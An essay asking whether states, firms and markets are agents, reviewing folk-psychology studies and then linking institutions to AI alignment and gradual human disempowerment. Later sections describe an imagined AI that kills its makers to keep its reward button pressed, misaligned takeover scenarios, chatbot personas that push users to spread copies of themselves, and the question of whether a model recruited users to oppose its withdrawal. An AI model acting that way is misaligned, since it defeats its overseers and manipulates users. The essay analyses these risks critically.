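In 1992 politicians agreed to split Czechoslovakia in two, although polls suggested that most citizens wanted to keep it together. To judge whether the politicians were right, we would normally ask how the split affected Czechs and Slovaks. If Czechoslovakia itself felt a desire to go on existing, asking only about Czechs and Slovaks would leave out one of the parties affected.

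Even if the country had a conscious desire, it wouldn't follow that this desire should have outweighed anyone else's. We would have no idea how strong it was, and Schwitzgebel says that people can argue that the United States is conscious without claiming to know what enforcing an embargo feels like. He asks whether ExxonMobil would also be conscious and have rights, and says he doesn't know. The idea is politically dangerous too, since fascists have long told people to sacrifice themselves to the higher life of the state. Another contributor to Duck of Minerva thinks the most important ethical question for Lerner is how to study state consciousness without endorsing violent ideologies.

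List thinks that if groups feel nothing, they can have rights only where those rights serve individual people, or perhaps animals. A company's right to make contracts is easy to justify this way. He doubts that the same kind of justification exists for the right to spend money on election campaigns, which the US Supreme Court upheld for corporations in *Citizens United* (2010). A company could still be responsible for an oil spill, because responsibility only requires it to be an agent in the functional sense.

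List's conclusion about rights depends on the further premise that only conscious things matter for their own sake. Someone who thinks it is good for any agent to get what it wants, even if it feels nothing, would reject this premise. But that view seems to imply that beating a chess program wrongs it, which few people would think.

### Whether observers supply the mind

We may see minds in groups only because we see minds so easily. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around, and nearly all the viewers described characters chasing and fighting one another. Since people see intentions even in moving shapes, a market that looks greedy is weak evidence that it is greedy.

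However, people don't ascribe every mental state this freely. In Knobe and Prinz's *Intuitions about consciousness* (2008), participants accepted that a firm can intend or want something, but not that it can feel. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average rating for whether the Acme Corporation could feel happy or sad was 1.8, compared with 5.6 for a chair that a sorceress had given a mind. So looking nothing like a human didn't seem to rule out feelings, and participants may have been applying something like Putnam's rule against minds made of other minds.

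Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, deny that these results show ordinary people have the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness. One problem is that a firm differs from a person in what it does as well as what it is made of, and participants may have been responding to either difference. In 2010, Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian compared Americans with people in Hong Kong and concluded that the reluctance to ascribe feelings to groups is partly cultural. If so, that reluctance is weak evidence that groups have no feelings.

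People sometimes attribute a preference to a group but not to any of its members, which suggests that "Acme intends" is not always shorthand for what Acme's managers intend. In *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions*, Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014) gave stories about groups to 116 people at Yale. In one, some members of a community association want punk at an event and hate classical music, while others want classical and dislike punk, so the association settles on classic rock. For stories like this, participants tended to agree that the group had the preference or belief in question and to deny that any member did. When opponents of the death penalty formed a history society made up only of themselves, participants also tended to say that the members wanted to fight the death penalty but the society did not.

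Jenkins and colleagues then scanned 19 people while they read sentences about what a man called George Hailwood thought or what United Food Corp. thought. Three brain regions that respond when we think about other people's minds were more active for both than for sentences that mentioned no mind. The researchers found no significant difference between the man and the company, though with so few participants they could easily have missed a small one. They also acknowledge that participants may have been picturing the company's staff. Even if participants weren't, the scans are evidence only of how people think about companies, and people might use the same brain regions to think about a ghost.

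### A market that climbs

People who talk about a share index are probably less likely to be picturing staff, because an index covers hundreds of unrelated firms. *Metaphors and the market* (Morris, Sheldon and colleagues, 2006) compared *agent metaphors*, such as "the Nasdaq climbed higher", with *object metaphors*, such as "the Nasdaq was pushed higher". Students saw price records and a commentator's description for six days, and forecast where the index would close the next day on a scale from 1 (much lower) to 7 (much higher). (The paper reports 64 students, but its statistics imply about 108.) The table shows how much higher the students' forecasts were after rising days than after falling days. A larger number means they more strongly expected the trend to continue.

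| Commentary | Prices in a graph | Prices in a table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent metaphor | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| Object metaphor | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| No metaphor | 0.42 | 0.93 |

When students saw a graph, agent metaphors made them much more inclined to expect the price trend to continue. Morris and colleagues consider this a mistake, because one day's movement in share prices doesn't predict the next day's. They think the metaphor leads people to treat the index as something with a goal that it will still have tomorrow.

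But the students may have taken "climbed" as a hint about what the commentator expected. Once the researchers allowed for this, the metaphors had no clear effect on the students' own forecasts. The researchers reply that such a hint should work equally well with a table of numbers, yet the metaphors had less effect with a table than with a graph. For the students' own forecasts, however, that difference was small enough to be chance.

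Morris and colleagues also collected 1,454 descriptions of three indexes from a CNBC programme in the first half of 2000. Of these, 569 used agent metaphors, which were more common when prices rose, while object metaphors were more common when prices fell. People buy and sell on both kinds of day, so a market has no more purpose when prices rise than when they fall, and the commentators were evidently responding to the direction of prices.

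We may also make the opposite mistake. Schwitzgebel thinks we are prejudiced against anything whose parts don't touch, which would make us too slow to recognise feeling in a scattered creature. Our intuitions about collectives are therefore poor evidence either way, but that doesn't show that no collective is an agent. Suppose people see a will in 90% of the systems that have aims and in 60% of those that don't. If we start out 50% confident that a particular ministry has aims, learning that people see a will in it should raise our confidence to only 60%. We would learn much more from what the ministry does when a court blocks its plans.

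## What the argument was meant to show about artificial intelligence

The 2022 commenter concluded that if people can't make their own institutions serve human preferences, they are unlikely to make a very capable AI do so, a task researchers call *alignment*. Someone might believe this because the two tasks are alike, or because those same institutions will build the AI.

The likeness between institutions and AI is weak evidence. Nobody designed the market system, and the people who run a ministry have careers to protect. But engineers choose what a program learns from, can run it a thousand times on the same problem, and can retrain it if they dislike the answers. For similar reasons, one member of the thread hoped AI would be the easier case. Valentine guessed the opposite, because a person already has the values in question.

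The premise is also too gloomy. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to limit the chemicals responsible, even though firms made money from them. But people usually correct their institutions after seeing harm, and the worry about a very capable machine is that its first serious failure might leave nobody able to correct it.

Others in the thread argued about what such a machine would pursue. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard example is a machine told to make paperclips, which turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. One commenter remarked that no popular ideology demands paperclips. Another suggested tax forms and slot machines as things institutions already produce to no good purpose. The best reply was that although institutions do pursue things people wouldn't choose, those things have no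 clear connection to whatever a misaligned AI would pursue. Reforming the institutions might therefore leave the AI just as dangerous.

Valentine agreed, and answered that the important question is which institutions will build artificial intelligence. He thought institutions were no better than people at making it serve their own interests, but much better at building it by accident. A company that wants profit could build a machine that ruins the company too.

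This is a better argument, and it doesn't depend on the company being a creature. Two firms that would each prefer another year of testing may both release early because each expects the other to, just as the shopkeepers both open on Sundays. Anyone who wants safe AI therefore has to think about the builders' incentives. But Valentine went further and called the usual technical work doomed. That doesn't follow, because even a firm under no pressure couldn't build a safe machine if nobody knew how.

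### Firms and states as earlier machines

People had compared institutions with superhuman machines long before Valentine's essay. In 2010 Cosma Shalizi wrote that the *singularity*, the point at which technology outruns human understanding, was over by the end of 1918. He identified its inhuman intelligences as the market system and modern bureaucracy. Crooked Timber adds mass democracy, which came to represent the imagined public of a whole country. The novelist Charles Stross told a hackers' conference in 2017 that corporations are old, slow AIs. In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman draws on Thomas Hobbes, who called the state an artificial man in 1651. Runciman argues that people have already handed much of their lives over to artificial agents, which can do things no person can, such as owe a debt for a century.

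*The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* starts with an imaginary AI whose makers reward it by pressing a button whenever it gives a right answer. The AI eventually kills them and arranges for the button to be pressed constantly. Profit rewards a firm in a similar way, since it usually comes from serving customers but can also come from cheating them.

The comparison is popular partly because people can use it to argue for opposite conclusions. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang used it in 2017 against Silicon Valley's fears. When Silicon Valley tries to imagine superintelligence, he wrote in a passage quoted in *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017), "what it comes up with is no-holds-barred capitalism". Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* calls corporations sociopaths but also a great force for good, and says intelligent machines will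 probably not be the nightmare people expect. Alexander replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepted the likeness and extended it to evolution, which optimises for reproduction, and to politics, which optimises for getting elected. If he is right, the likeness is no reason to worry less about AI, because corporations and AI could both be dangerous.

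A stronger objection is that firms aren't very superhuman. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* uses Bostrom's distinction between thinking faster than people, thinking better, and combining many minds. Firms only combine minds. They can design every part of a smartphone because thousands of people can work on the parts separately. But ten thousand average physicists would probably not have found general relativity. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. Firms also waste much of what their members know. *The UFAI among us*, which describes corporations as AIs made of people, says they pass information down a hierarchy well but up it badly.

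A simple calculation shows how little asking more people can help. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and a firm asks several people and uses the best idea.

| People asked | Average quality of the best idea |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |

Each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before. Even these figures overstate how well the firm would do, since colleagues with similar training tend to have similar ideas and managers may not recognise the best one. When AlphaGo beat the go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, one of its most important moves looked like a mistake to professional commentators, so a committee of professionals would probably have rejected it.

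Centuries of living with firms are poor evidence that AI is safe, because a machine might lack two limits that firms have. Firms react slowly enough for governments to keep up with them, at least sometimes, and they can't adopt a plan that none of their managers understands.

### Social technologies

Shalizi later helped draw a different lesson from the comparison. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that large AI models, such as those behind chatbots, belong with markets and bureaucracies, but that none of these is an agent. All of them condense what many people know into a form others can use. A price does this for supply and demand, Scott's registers for a population, and a language model for an enormous quantity of text.

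Every such summary leaves things out. Market prices may ignore the damage from carbon emissions, and before 2008 central banks watched a few variables and paid little attention to housing. Language models tend to be least accurate about what was rare in their training text. Farrell and colleagues think people mistake these systems for agents because anything so large is hard to think about clearly, and because stories have always used characters to pass on knowledge.

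They reserve the word "agent" for things that perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs and form new goals, and in March 2025 they thought AI systems were very far from this. That judgment soon became dated, as companies now sell systems, built on large models, that write a program, run it, read the error message and try another approach. These systems are much more like the chess program than the wheat market. The description may still fit a model without tools or a task. A system can also be both an agent and a means of processing information, as a firm may be an agent on Pettit's account and still process information for its members.

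Farrell and colleagues are more persuasive about history. People eventually created libel laws and peer review for print, and deposit insurance and financial regulators for markets. They campaigned for these over long periods and had to revise them constantly. But this history doesn't guarantee that people can do the same quickly.

### How people could lose influence gradually

If people do keep institutions roughly in line with what they want, AI might remove the means by which they do it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make this argument in six steps:

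1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems need their work and thought.
3. If AI supplies the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
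5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others.
6. People could end up unable to influence what happens, or even to feed themselves.

In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and wages have made up around 60% of national income for over a century. Firms serve people because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. If firms stopped needing that work, much of the economy could grow without human customers. In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander described automated firms that trade with one another. A mine could sell iron to a robot factory, for example, and the factory could sell robots to the mine.

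An invented example shows how the same thing could happen to a state. Schools cost 6 billion a year and raise people's earnings by 20 billion, of which the government takes 40% in tax. It gets back 8 billion, so even a ruler who cared only about revenue would pay for the schools. If AI does most skilled work and schooling raises earnings by only 5 billion, the government gets back 2 billion and loses 4 billion. Funding for the schools then depends on voters or on the ruler's kindness.

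Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. During the Moscow coup of August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed. Automated forces might not refuse such an order. Ideologies have also needed people, so an ideology that killed all its believers would die out. If AI systems could write, spread and act on an ideology, that ideology could do more harm and still survive.

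Kulveit and colleagues think the usual remedies may shift the problem elsewhere. For example, if a government taxes AI firms and pays everyone an income, people rely on the state for money when it no longer depends on them.

The argument relies heavily on the idea that people lose influence when nobody needs their work. Saudi Arabia's oil revenue supports this, but Norway also has a great deal of oil and has remained democratic, probably because it was already a democracy when it found the oil. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians still fear them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners have always lived in states run by working people, many of them the pensioners' own children. There has not yet been a state whose officials, soldiers and taxpayers were mostly machines.

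### How much of this requires agents

Very little of the argument requires institutions to be agents. Kulveit and colleagues say that no AI needs to scheme for power, and that "individuals and institutions following their local incentives" could produce the whole result. It is enough for managers to automate to keep up with their rivals and for customers to like the lower prices. Kulveit and colleagues call a system aligned if it satisfies what people want. A road network can be aligned in this sense, so an individualist could accept all six steps.

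Their language changes when they describe the worst outcome, in which states become "totalitarian, self-serving entities" that see people as threats. This sounds like Valentine's creatures. But selection could produce much the same behaviour if automated states that spent less on people outgrew the rest. A small group of rulers who no longer needed anybody's consent could also produce it.

Automation may cause more trouble for the individualist. Steinbeck's tenants were right that a bank is only made of men. Each man can in principle refuse to do what he hates, and his reasons for not refusing help explain what the bank does. If programs made all the loans and set their own targets, the bank would have no staff whose wishes could explain its behaviour. An individualist could try to trace that behaviour to the programmers or shareholders, but these people might not understand what the bank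 was doing, and the shortest accurate explanation might have to mention the programs' aims.

### A personal AI for everyone

One proposed remedy is to give each person an AI that understands and defends their interests. Kulveit and colleagues include it among their suggestions, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt recommended it as one of the best. Kulveit later said he thinks it would help only a little, because states and firms would get AIs too. He finds it hard to imagine a world in which every citizen had one but the government and the AI companies did not.

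Kulveit makes a comparison with suing a large company. At present the company can hire better lawyers, but they are human, and you may outthink them on a given point. If both sides use AI, the company can buy far more computing power. Its AIs can also share information and work towards one goal, while the AIs of a million customers each have a different goal. He concludes that people would still need something like a state, designed to preserve their power.

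Your chance of winning depends on how much legal skill the extra computing adds. Suppose each side's chance of winning is its share of the total legal skill. If the company's lawyers are twice as good as yours, you win one case in three. If skill comes from AI and rises in proportion to spending, and the company spends a hundred times as much as you, you win one case in 101. If skill rises only with the square root of spending, you win one in eleven. Kulveit admits that nobody has a good theory of this. His group began experiments in which AIs bargained with one another, but cut almost all of them for lack of money.

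He describes states and firms as strategic entities with goals, but the argument also works if we refer only to the people who control them. The difference affects the remedy. If a few executives and ministers gained the power that everyone else lost, limits on those people might be enough. If competition forced them, too, to hand decisions to AI, replacing those leaders would change very little.

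### Whether competition destroys values

In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge gave a more hopeful account of competition, questioning Alexander's fear that competition among many AIs would eliminate everything except the drive to compete. Plankton compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean, and this has produced a huge variety of species. Human kindness and loyalty also evolved under competition, because groups that cooperate are stronger than individuals who don't. Earlier that year, Millidge had argued that owning capital wouldn't protect people, since English landowners lost power to industrialists despite starting out rich.

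One condition for cooperation is that the parties expect to meet again. Suppose that each week the village shopkeepers have a three in four chance of facing the same choice the next week, and that if one ever opens on a Sunday, the other will open every Sunday after that. Staying closed is then worth 12 points on average, compared with 10 for opening. Millidge's other conditions include good communication and roughly equal power. He accepts that AIs might not meet them, for instance if some became far stronger than others.

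The equal-power condition is also the one people might fail to meet. AIs could cooperate well with one another and leave people out, as people did with horses. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in 1915 but about 3 million in 1960, after tractors and lorries took over their work. People start from a much better position than horses did because they own property and can vote. But Millidge's argument is mainly a reply to the fear that the future will contain nothing like human values, and it is less reassuring to anyone worried that people will lose influence.

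### Personas that spread

Some ideas already spread partly through AI. *Ontology for AI Cults and Cyborg Egregores* uses the term *cyborg egregore* for an egregore that runs on both human and AI thinking, and notes that such an egregore could benefit the AI while harming the people, or the reverse.

The documented cases are modest. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became emotional, defensive or hostile. Users posted these conversations, journalists wrote about them, and later models learned from the text. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a few lines of prompting could make another company's model, Llama 3.1, behave like Sydney. People and machines together copied the persona, but there is no sign that Sydney seeks another way to spread when a company trains a model not to imitate it.

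In 2025 Adele Lopez, writing on LessWrong, collected cases of chatbot personas that encouraged users to post prompts which would produce a similar persona in someone else's conversation, much as a chain letter spreads. Her cases came from what users had chosen to post, so they can't show how common the behaviour was or how much of it the users had asked for.

When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. The users' attachment to the model is enough to explain the protest, without supposing that the model had recruited people to defend it. Kulveit thinks something like that could happen, but that it is mostly not what we see now.
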